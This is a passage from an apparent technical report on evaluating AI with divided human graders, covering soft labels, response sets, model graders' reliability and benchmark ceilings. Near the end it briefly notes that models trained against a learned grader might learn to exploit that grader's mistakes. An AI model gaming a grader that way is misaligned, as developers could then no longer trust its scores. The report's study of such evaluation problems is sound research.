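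*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset released in two versions, and comparing them shows what a summary loses. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on which people's values differ. They rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (strongly avoid) to 10 (strongly want), and could add their own. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including criteria that conflict. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

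One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The core version doesn't mention religion, so someone who read only that version wouldn't know that participants wanted different things. Even the full version has been filtered, because language models first removed criteria they classed as unclear, irrelevant or contradictory.

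### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of graders who chose each answer. If 60 of 100 graders call a reply harmful and 40 call it acceptable, the soft label is 60/40, while the majority label is just "harmful". To score a model against a soft label, we need the probability it gives each answer. The usual measure is log loss, also known as cross-entropy, and lower is better:

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

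Here $q_k$ is the share of graders who chose answer $k$, and $p_k$ is the model's probability for that answer. With a majority label, $q_k$ is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the others. Suppose model X gives "harmful" a probability of 0.95 and model Y gives it 0.60.

| | Probability of "harmful" | Log loss against the majority label | Log loss against the 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
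| Model Y | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

X does much better against the majority label. Against the split, its loss is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 3.00 = 1.23, because it gave only 0.05 probability to an answer that 40% of graders chose. Y's loss is 0.67, the lowest any prediction can achieve on this item, so changing only the label reverses the ranking. A test that only counted correct answers would show no difference, since both models favour "harmful".

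The right ranking depends on the question. Y is better if the builder wants to know how people would grade the reply, but if the item has one right answer, X's confidence may be justified. Suppose 40% of readers accept the mistaken critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia. A model that gives a 95% probability that the critique fails has a better answer than one that gives 60%, but it would have a worse log loss against the readers' split. Soft labels therefore suit value-laden items better than items with a demonstrable answer. The prompt should also ask the model to predict the graders' answers rather than give its own.

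Most evaluations have too few graders per item to estimate how a population is divided on that item, but a builder can still use the grades to compare models. Log loss is linear in the graders' shares, so random errors in those shares tend to cancel out over many items. Suppose we had 1,000 items like this one, each graded by one randomly chosen person. About 600 graders would give the majority answer and 400 the other, so X's average loss would still be about 1.23 and Y's about 0.67.

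Some studies instead report the absolute difference between the model's probability and the share of graders who chose the label. With five graders per item, a model that correctly predicts 60% will seem wrong by 17 percentage points on average, just because the panels vary. Log loss is safer for small panels, provided the graders are a random sample of the people the builder cares about.

### Response sets

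Soft labels still assume that each grader has one answer. But a grader may think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both defensible for the same comment, because the instructions are vague or the context is missing. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They propose asking each grader for a response set, which contains every answer that could reasonably apply.

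When graders can pick only one answer, very different situations can look the same. Suppose 100 graders assess each of three comments.

| Comment | Only "toxic" is defensible | Only "not toxic" is defensible | Both are defensible | Split when graders must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60/40 |
| B | 45 | 25 | 30 (15 choose each) | 60/40 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 (60 choose "toxic") | 60/40 |

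Graders of comment A form two opposed camps, while graders of comment C all agree that either answer is acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the task is fully specified. A task is fully specified when graders have a distinct option for each possible response set, such as a "maybe" that they must choose whenever both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable.

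They then compare four ways of turning people's grades into a standard for checking a model grader. The next table applies each way to comment B.

| Graders give | The builder keeps | Standard for comment B | Measures of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | The most common answer | "Toxic" | Hit rate, kappa, alpha |
| One answer | The share choosing each answer | 0.60 and 0.40 | KL divergence, cross-entropy |
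| Every defensible answer | Each answer that enough graders accept | Both, if half is enough | Coverage |
| Every defensible answer | The share accepting each answer | 0.75 and 0.55 | Mean squared error |

Hit rate is how often the model grader's top answer matches the graders' top answer. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The KL divergence from the graders' distribution to the model's equals the log loss minus the lowest possible log loss. In the earlier example, it is 0.56 for X and 0 for Y.

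The choice affects decisions. Suppose a website removes any comment that at least 70% of graders would accept calling toxic. It would remove comment B, at 75%, and keep comment A, at 60%. A builder who had only the forced choices would see no difference between the two comments.

Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial models on 11 grading tasks, each with at least three human grades per item, covering properties such as relevance, fluency, coherence, factual consistency and toxicity. For each measure of agreement, they picked the model grader that scored best, then checked how well it could decide which outputs to filter out and estimate how common a property is.

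The choice of measure often changed which grader looked best. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models under forced-choice validation, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. With response sets as the standard, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. In the published version of the study, Guerdan and colleagues extended the comparison to nine models and reported a largest loss of 31%. On the fluency of summaries, the grader that ranked best on one forced-choice measure misestimated the share of fluent summaries by an additional 28 percentage points. On one of the inference tasks, however, the same grader did best on both the usual measure and the practical test.

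These reversals happened because graders resolved their uncertainty differently. On fluency, the estimated chance that a model that answered "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. A model grader can therefore accept the same answers as defensible that people do, yet choose differently when only one answer is allowed.

The researchers had people's forced choices but simulated their response sets, so these results are not direct evidence about people. They tried various assumptions about how often a person who chose one answer would also accept the other, taking the range from the models' behaviour and using the same rate for every item in a task. They also defined success at the two practical jobs by response sets, which favours measures that use them. The study shows how much the choice of measure could matter, but not that Mistral Small agrees best with people about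 toxicity.

The practical advice is still sensible. The easiest fix is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. If a builder already has forced choices, collecting both kinds of grade for a small sample can recover much of the missing information. In the simulations, 100 such paired grades worked almost as well as complete response sets. If only forced choices are available, the KL divergence described above was usually the best measure.

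The method requires a fixed list of answers, so it doesn't directly fit LMCA's scale from 0 to 1. A builder could instead ask each grader for the lowest and highest scores they would defend. If the four ranges for the critique about the lost legs overlapped, the graders would disagree less than it seems from their scores.

### Modelling individual graders

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates how each grader grades. It assumes that each item has a correct grade that nobody can observe, and that each grader has characteristic habits, such as being strict or careless. The method first treats the majority label on each item as correct and estimates how often each grader gives each label for each correct grade. It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible correct grade for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

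For example, suppose grader A is right 90% of the time, and graders B and C are each right 60% of the time. A calls an answer correct, and B and C call it incorrect. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common, the probability that the answer is correct is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.144}{0.180} = 0.80$$

The AI system that wrote the answer gets 0.80 credit. It would get 0 under a majority vote and 0.33 if its credit were the share of graders who approved. The method also flags an item as ambiguous when the probabilities leave the correct grade uncertain.

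Bonagiri and colleagues wanted rankings of AI systems that don't change much when some graders drop out, although a stable ranking can still be wrong. On MT-Bench, where pairs of graders agreed only 53% of the time, their method gave more stable rankings than a majority vote. On two datasets with more agreement, every method gave perfectly stable rankings, but each dataset compared only two systems. On a small medical dataset, the new method was slightly less stable than the alternatives.

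The bigger problem for value-laden items is that the method assumes there is one correct grade. If 100 graders are each right 70% of the time and split 60 to 40, the method calculates odds of more than 20 million to one in favour of the majority answer. Those odds are justified if the graders are independently trying to detect a fact. But if 40% of them have different values, the method erases their view almost completely. It also estimates graders' reliability mainly from how often they agree with each other, so a consistent dissenter will look like a bad grader. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such models could hide genuine minority perspectives.

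A builder can avoid this by predicting each grader's labels without assuming any label is correct. The inferred safety rules of Oesterling and colleagues are an example, but this approach needs many labels from each grader.

### Reporting by group

A soft label of 60/40 could come from two equally large groups that are each split 60/40, or from two that are split 90/10 and 30/70. Only separate results for each group show the difference, so the builder has to know each grader's group and recruit enough people from each group.

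OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows how hard this is in practice. It compared the preferences of about 1,000 people with OpenAI's Model Spec. Participants ranked four possible replies to each prompt, and a reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, then adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others.

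That study focused on preferences the participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research. This makes the 80% hard to interpret. If people are split 60/40 over two replies, no ranking can agree with more than 60% of them. Some of the remaining 20% may therefore reflect disagreement among participants rather than with the Spec.

The CoVal criteria, from the same participants, give more detail about what people wanted. In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 prompts, Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score new replies. The higher-scoring reply won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria predicted the crowd's combined preference better than individual preferences, as one would expect when people disagree.

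However, their scoring rule removes much of the disagreement that the dataset keeps. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If all 16 people rate a criterion 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. If eight rate it 10 and eight rate it −10, its weight is 0, the same as if all 16 were indifferent to it.

For contested prompts, Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting results for different subgroups or with different weights. In one of their examples, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5 Thinking met all four core criteria, while GPT-5 Chat met two. Chat didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love or provide enough conversation starters and a short script. If we drop the criterion about love because some people object to it, Thinking still leads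 by three to two, so its lead doesn't depend only on the contested value. If we also drop the criterion about the script, the models tie.

Results for subgroups would need more data. Each prompt had about 17 participants, fewer than one for each of the 19 countries, so a builder could compare countries only by pooling many prompts.

### Predicting which items will divide people

If a model could predict disagreement, builders could assign more graders to the items that need them. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict disagreement over which values underlie an argument. Training a model directly on whether an argument was subjective flagged subjective arguments significantly better than predicting the values and inferring disagreement from those predictions. Adding a contrastive loss, which trains a model to represent similar examples similarly,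 didn't improve performance.

The direct approach is practical because the builder only needs to know where people disagreed. But the graders were identifying the values behind an argument, not applying their own. A model that can tell when people will see different values in an argument may be worse at predicting whether they will find it convincing.

General-purpose language models can also predict disagreement, but how well they do so depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared asking a model what proportion of people would choose a label with asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Asking for the proportion was better at identifying divided items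 in 95% of matched comparisons. This isn't surprising, since a model that correctly predicts a 60/40 split should name the majority label all ten times, and the count would then show no disagreement.

Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, trained on problems with checkable answers. On highly divided items, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of matched comparisons. But when chat models reasoned step by step before answering, their predictions usually improved. So the problem may be training on single correct answers rather than reasoning itself. These results show how often predictions were better, not by how much. The models date from early 2025, so the findings may not apply to current ones.

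Other studies measure models' own choices. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), many of the 25 models picked the same action nearly every time in situations where people were split almost evenly. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) similarly found that Claude 4.5 and GPT models were much less likely than people to be near an even split on moral scenarios. These studies don't test whether models can predict disagreement, because a model that always recommends the same action may still correctly predict that half of people would choose differently.

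Some evidence suggests that models express more uncertainty on items where graders disagree. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, every model answered "hard to say" more often when one of three graders dissented than when all three agreed, and more often still when all three gave different answers. A builder could use these "hard to say" answers as a rough signal of which items need more graders.

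Developers can also train models to match the spread of human answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found that such training generalized imperfectly to new examples from the same domain. On other tasks, the models' answers stayed coherent but changed unpredictably. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) instead adjusts a model grader's internal representations without retraining it. The adjustment made estimates about a population more precise when few human labels were available, but retraining matched the human distribution more closely.

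For now, it makes more sense to use predicted disagreement to decide which items need more graders than to use it in place of graders. The builder should also assign extra graders to a random sample of items with low predicted disagreement, because otherwise nobody will find the disagreements that the model failed to predict.

### Telling dissent from carelessness

Careless grading can also produce a split, especially a lopsided one. If graders answer a yes-or-no question at random 10% of the time, an item on which they all really agree will show a 95/5 split. A 60/40 split on the same item would require random answers 80% of the time. A builder can estimate the actual rate of random answers from control items with obvious answers, then see which splits carelessness could explain.

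Ni and colleagues included an item in their divided set only if at least two graders disagreed with the majority. Suppose each of five graders makes a mistake on 5% of clear items. At least one will dissent by mistake on about 23% of clear items, but two or more will do so on only about 2%. The rule also hides real minority views. If 20% of people hold a view, only about a quarter of five-person panels will include two or more of them. The rule is useful for finding items that clearly divide people, but a builder shouldn't use it to delete single dissenting labels from the published data.

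### From a distribution to a decision

A distribution of answers doesn't determine what a model should do, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* calls the ideal behaviour under genuine disagreement an open question. Copying the distribution is often a poor answer. Suppose 60% of users want an assistant to ask before booking a flight with a tight connection, and 40% want it to book immediately. An assistant that always asks satisfies 60% of users. One that asks at random 60% of the time matches the distribution but satisfies only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). An assistant that learns each user's preference could do better than both.

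When a single rule has to apply to everyone, the choice of rule should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Guerdan and colleagues leave that choice to whoever uses the grades. A children's website might remove any comment that at least 20% of graders would call toxic, while an archive for researchers might keep any comment that fewer than 80% would. Both can use the same labels, but they couldn't if the builder had published only the majority's answer.

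Some relevant considerations don't appear in the labels. When OpenAI reviewed proposed changes to the Model Spec, it also considered risks that people judging one reply at a time can't see, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. OpenAI has raised the possibility of offering several defaults that reflect different perspectives.

An evaluation can therefore score how well a model predicts the split separately from whether it follows the builder's rule for divided cases. If the rule in the flight example is to ask, the ideal model would predict a 60/40 split and still ask every time.

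## Using language models as graders

Many evaluations use language models as graders because models are faster and cheaper than people. Models have the most trouble with the items that divide people, even though they receive the same codebook for every item. They also add errors of their own.

### The same items are hard for both

Nakamura and colleagues gave the texts from their 14 political-science studies to three people and 13 language models. In the seven studies where the people agreed more with each other (an average alpha of 0.61), every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an average alpha with people between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, where the human average was only 0.28, the same 12 models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44.

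In the harder studies, these models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. A model can do this by having fewer quirks. Suppose each person's labels correlate at 0.53 with the average view of a large group, and one person's quirks are unrelated to another's. Two people's labels will then correlate at about 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.28. A model whose labels correlate at 0.80 with the group's view will correlate with each person at about 0.53 × 0.80 = 0.42. Such a model is a good guide to the typical reading of a text, but the typical reading could still be wrong.

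Models also disagreed more, both with people and with each other, on the texts that divided people. In the studies with higher agreement, models matched one person's label on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed, and on 66% when they didn't. In the studies with lower agreement, the figures were 81% and 65%. In both groups of studies, the chance that two randomly drawn models gave different labels rose from about 8% to about 25% on the texts that divided people.

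Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human graders. That seems fair for tasks like theirs, in which graders decide whether a text contains a given concept. GPT-5.5 both helped write the codebooks and served as a grader, which may be a problem, but the main findings held in three further studies that used the original researchers' codebooks. The conclusion may not extend to LMCA or TASTE, because none of the 14 tasks required graders to judge whether an argument or a plan was good.

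*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in judgements of chatbot replies. Professional scriptwriters wrote the conversations for its dataset, UPHELD, and language models wrote alternative versions of individual turns. Five people scored how similar each alternative was to the original in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable continuation. The average kappa between people was 0.33. The next table shows how well a model grader matched the most common human score.

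| People who gave the most common score | Model grader's agreement with it, 1–5 scale | Model grader's agreement with it, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four of five | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Part of this rise is inevitable, because a score that only two people in five chose is a poor standard to match. The dataset also includes random replies and close rewordings of the original, which people agreed on most and any grader should find easy. The 0.63 is more revealing, because even when five people gave exactly the same score, the model grader often gave a different one. It may simply have used the scale differently, since its yes-or-no answers were much closer to people's.

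### Why matching human agreement isn't enough

A very bad model grader can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, yet developers often cite such agreement to defend their graders. Suppose 100 yes-or-no items all have a right answer. People get the 60 easy ones right but do no better than chance on the 40 hard ones, so two people will agree on about 60 + 20 = 80 items. The table shows how three model graders would compare.

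| Model grader | Easy items right | Hard items right | Total right | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 100 | 80% |
| B | 60 | 0 | 60 | 80% |
| C | 54 | 40 | 94 | 74% |

When people are evenly divided on an item, a model will match half of them whatever it answers, so agreement on those items can't show whether the model is right. Grader A gets every hard item right and grader B gets every one wrong, but both agree with people exactly as often as people agree with each other. Judged by agreement, grader C looks like the worst, although it gets 34 more items right than B.

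*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects real data. Five people and Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether one sentence followed from another.

| How the five people answered | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between the people's majority and the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
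| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model made mistakes on items that all five people found clear, and it appears as good as a person in the top row only because of its advantage on items where people disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a grader that chose labels at random. When enough items were uncertain, even this grader could seem to agree with people better than they agreed with each other, because when two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a random third answer always matches one of them.

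The second row makes the model look slightly worse than it should relative to people, because Elangovan and colleagues selected items on which people agreed perfectly. A sixth person would probably have fallen short of 1.00 too. But the last column favors the model by comparing two majorities, which are more stable than the individual answers behind the human figures. A fairer test would compare the model and one extra person with the same group of people.

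Models and people can also make the same mistakes. If both accept the flawed critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia, for example, their agreement will be high.

### Different grades on repeated runs

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it can give the same item different grades on different runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source. In another, they chose the better of two chatbots' answers or declared a tie.

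| Model grader | Alpha across runs, consistency of summaries | Alpha across runs, better chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All three models were less consistent on the chatbot comparisons, which depend more on taste. The most consistent, Qwen3, gave the same verdict on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. The newer models did better on both tasks, so current models may well be more consistent.

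Builders can remove the variation between runs by making the model always choose the most likely word, but repeatable grades aren't necessarily more accurate. On the summaries, Qwen3 was right 79.4% of the time on an average run, 79.2% with the randomness turned off, and 80.6% when three runs were decided by majority vote. (These figures give equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.) The other two models gained 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points from a majority vote. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that turning off the randomness hurts performance, but compared with a single run, the loss was at most 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. The main drawback is that the builder can no longer benefit from combining several runs.

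Averaging reduces random errors only. If a model grader overrates confident writing on every run, the average of 100 runs will overrate it too.

### How models did on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on TASTE's pairs of research proposals. The best model as of August 2026, Fable 5, agreed with the gold label on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The worst agreed on about 41%.

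A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. Fable 5 did improve when it reasoned more before answering, from 48% to 60% when comparing pairs and from 46% to 58% when scoring one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

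Newer models didn't do better. Those released after Fable 5, including Claude Opus 5, all scored within the range that guessing could explain.

One of the two weaknesses Baig and colleagues found was sensitivity to order. Swapping the two proposals changed the probability a model gave one of them by up to 25 percentage points. For example, a model might give a proposal a 60% chance of being preferred when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, which reverses the choice. Baig and colleagues averaged the two orders so that neither proposal benefited from its position. Models with larger shifts still tended to score worse, perhaps because position has more influence on a model that barely distinguishes the proposals' quality.

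The other weakness was that the models paid too much attention to the prompt, the question each proposal was meant to address. They were given the graders' rubric, which included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the prompt. Even so, the prompt appeared to drive their stated reasons 42% of the time when both proposals came from the same prompt, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. Some difference is natural, since it is easier to compare how well two proposals answer a question when the question is the same. But removing the prompt raised accuracy on same-prompt pairs by 17 percentage points, so the prompt probably did mislead the models. That estimate comes from only 18 pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs.

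Giving the models examples of researchers' preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. Models that saw examples often relied on crude rules based on, for instance, which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

The gap between 60% and 77% may overstate how much better people are at this. When Baig and colleagues announced the benchmark, a reader asked whether the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements while the models could not. The gold labels do record what researchers preferred after discussion. A closer comparison would be how often other researchers' scores before any discussion matched the same gold labels.

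A low score on TASTE also doesn't mean that a model has poor research judgement in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a different part of that judgement by having models and 24 human experts design a series of experiments on fixed research problems. A separate AI system wrote the code, so programming ability mattered less. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the best human attempt with less than half the computing power (a ratio of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Researchers can check the results of experiments, whereas Baig and colleagues had no such results and had to use researchers' preferences as the standard. However, TasteVal doesn't test judgement about whether a problem is worth working on, which was one of the things the TASTE researchers disagreed about.

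### Training a grader on expert ratings

Training may fix some of these weaknesses. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, trained on expert ratings from LMCA. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. The final score was the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, rather than one digit drawn at random. If the model put half its probability on 6 and half on 8, the critique would score 7 every time.

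During training, the researchers rewarded the model for placing probability near the expert's rating as well as exactly on it, partly because the expert's ratings are uncertain, so a near miss should be penalized only slightly. This also kept the model from getting the average right by, for example, splitting its probability equally between the two ends of the scale when the rating was in the middle.

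The trained model ordered the test critiques better than the untrained one in all five splits of the data into training and test sets. Training closed about half the gap between the untrained model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076. With four times as many passes through the training data, it fell to 0.053, even though the model trained on fewer critiques (262 instead of 343).

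Most of the improvement was on weak critiques. In one test set, the human expert had rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Untrained model's average score | Scored 0.9 or higher before training | Scored 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The order of the critiques improved, which wouldn't happen if the model had only lowered every score equally. The two zeros wouldn't prove much on their own, because a model that lowered every score would also stop giving 0.9 to bad critiques.

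The untrained model was nearly three times as likely to give a very high score to a worthless critique if a language model had written it. Fluent or confident writing may have misled the model, but filtering could also explain part of the difference. The team used model graders to filter model-written critiques before adding them to LMCA, so the bad critiques that remained were more likely to be ones that such graders overrate.

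Selection alone can make an unbiased grader seem biased towards model-written text. Suppose language models write 1,000 worthless critiques and a model grader overrates 100 of them, the same 10% as for critiques written by people. If a filter keeps all 100 of those and a quarter of the other 900, 325 critiques remain and the grader overrates 31% of them. The actual effect was probably smaller, since the researchers call the selection fairly weak and note that nobody had chosen the critiques to fool this particular model. The untrained model also gave the worthless human-written critiques an average score of 0.62, so it had trouble with weak arguments by people too.

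The researchers then tested whether the trained model had merely learned to recognise a writing style. When they had the critiques reworded, both models gave them almost the same scores as the originals, and the trained model kept its advantage. Translating the critiques into Mandarin was a harder test, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. Longer training seemed to help here too. On the split where they tried it, the error on the translated critiques fell from 0.098 before training to 0.055.

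These checks make it unlikely that the model had just memorised phrases. It could still use cues that survive rewriting, such as the number of points a critique makes or the kind of objection it raises. A more direct test would be to have a person and a language model each write up the same weak objection and compare the grader's scores.

One person supplied nearly all of LMCA's ratings, so the model may also have learned some of her personal judgements, for instance about how much credit a vague critique deserves. Comparing the trained model with the other LMCA graders would help show how much of the improvement reflects a better understanding of arguments. If developers used the model to train others, those models might learn to write critiques that exploit its remaining mistakes. The researchers expect this to be a major challenge.

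### Using disagreement to find unclear rules

Disagreement between model graders can show a builder where a codebook needs work. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for unclear rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. They used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that force an assistant to choose between two values, such as doing what a user asks and giving sound business advice. Three model graders then read the full Model Spec and judged whether each of 5,000 replies by OpenAI's models complied with it.

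| Model graders | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

Fleiss' kappa for the three graders was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the assistant wrote one. o3 judged the reply compliant because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the rules on factual accuracy. Both arguments were reasonable, and the rules evidently didn't settle whether an omission can make a reply inaccurate. Disagreements like this one can help identify what to clarify in the Model Spec.

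Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights. Some may also come from differences in strictness. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of replies as problematic and o3 flagged 35.5%, so they would disagree on at least 12.6% even if they ranked the replies identically. They disagreed on 32.5%, so strictness can't explain all of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also found that none of the three graders was consistently the strictest.

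Zhang and colleagues also treated disagreement in the assistants' behaviour as a sign of problems in the rules. For 9.7% of the requests that OpenAI's five models answered very differently, the graders' majority verdict was that all five had broken the rules, compared with 0.7% of the requests they answered similarly. Zhang and colleagues reason that if the rules were clear, at least one of five very different replies should usually comply. Looking for such requests is a good way to find cases worth reading, but the result is weaker evidence that the rules are at fault. Some requests may just be hard to answer well, and the verdicts came from the same three graders who often disagreed about what the rules meant.

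Nakamura and colleagues recommend a similar method for revising codebooks. People first grade a small random sample and fix the obvious problems. Several models then grade more items, people review the ones on which the models disagree, and the builder revises the codebook until clearer instructions stop helping. The builder should first exclude any model that agrees with people much less than they agree with each other, because its disagreements may only show that it can't follow the codebook. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the instructions on an adversary's domestic politics, several recent models' agreement with people reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64, while the two weakest models got worse.

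This method can't find rules that every model misreads in the same way, so people should also review some items the models agree on.

If some items remain ambiguous, the builder can report a range instead of forcing a label. Suppose a model grader checks 1,000 replies, and 100 of them have more than one defensible label. If 300 of the other 900 break the rules, then between 30% and 40% of all replies do, depending on how the ambiguous ones are labeled. Nakamura and colleagues show how to estimate such a range from disagreement between models plus human review of a random sample, so people don't have to read every item.

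### Validating a model grader on contested items

A builder who wants to use a model grader on contested items can test it as follows.

1. Choose a validation sample from the replies of every model that the grader will assess. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, chose their grader by comparing its verdicts with one person's on replies from only two models. They warn that this could put models with a different writing style at a disadvantage.

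2. Have at least three people grade the sample independently, using the same codebook as the model. Leave out one person at a time, and compare both that person and the model with the rest. This shows whether replacing a human grader with the model would make agreement better or worse.

3. Report the results separately for items on which the remaining people agreed and items on which they split. If the model does clearly worse than the left-out person on the first group, it is making mistakes that people don't make. This needs a reasonably large sample, since even with 100 such items, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

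4. On the items that split people, don't count every departure from the majority as an error. Check whether the model can predict the split, or collect response sets and check whether it accepts the answers that people find defensible.

5. Include some contested-looking items whose answer an expert can demonstrate, such as the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia. These can reveal a model that shares a popular mistake, which agreement with ordinary graders can't.

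6. Grade the sample several times, with the order of the options reversed, with the wording changed, and with and without any context that the codebook tells graders to ignore. Large changes in the grades show what besides the construct affects them. Averaging several runs and both orders is worth the cost if it makes the grades more accurate.

7. Ask an expert to read the largest disagreements without knowing which grade came from the model. The cause may be the model, the person, the codebook or the way the builder calculates scores. Kierans and colleagues found that a reply could get no credit for splitting one correct claim, that deception and breaking promises are wrong, into two. Their model grader compared each half with the full claim and matched neither.

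8. Repeat the test on new items after changing the model, the prompt or the codebook. A grader that passed on one version of an evaluation may fail on the next, and a builder who keeps adjusting the prompt to suit the same sample will end up with an agreement figure that is too high.

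## Judging what a score can support

A builder can validate a model grader carefully and still have noisy human labels. Noise limits every score calculated from those labels, because even a perfect system won't match all of them if they are partly random. A score of 60 might be poor or close to the best possible, and on a small benchmark it might also be luck.

### How noise lowers the ceiling

Random errors in two sets of scores make the correlation between them look weaker than it is. Statisticians call this attenuation:

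$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{labels}} \times R_{\text{system}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation we would see if neither the labels nor the system's scores contained random error, and the two $R$s are their reliabilities. A perfect system has a true correlation of 1 and gives an item the same score every time, so its reliability is also 1. If the labels have a reliability of 0.72, we would expect a perfect system to have an observed correlation of √0.72, or about 0.85, which is the ceiling.

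Real systems' correlations fall further because their scores vary between runs. A system with a true correlation of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.80 would have a correlation of 0.90 × √(0.72 × 0.80), or 0.68, with the same labels. Averaging several runs recovers part of the loss, and LMCA does this when testing models on its critiques.

The 0.72 is an illustration, chosen because it leads to a familiar number. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85. They base this estimate on how well the experts agreed with one another, but they did not do the calculation above.

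LMCA makes up 60% of Cooper and colleagues' combined index, and the other two benchmarks are nearly noiseless. With an LMCA ceiling of about 85, the index has a ceiling of about 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, with a margin of error of 2.1. The other two benchmarks can contribute at most 40 of those points, so its LMCA score must be at least 56. Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA scores are still well below the ceiling, and they loosely expect the benchmark to start saturating around August 2027.

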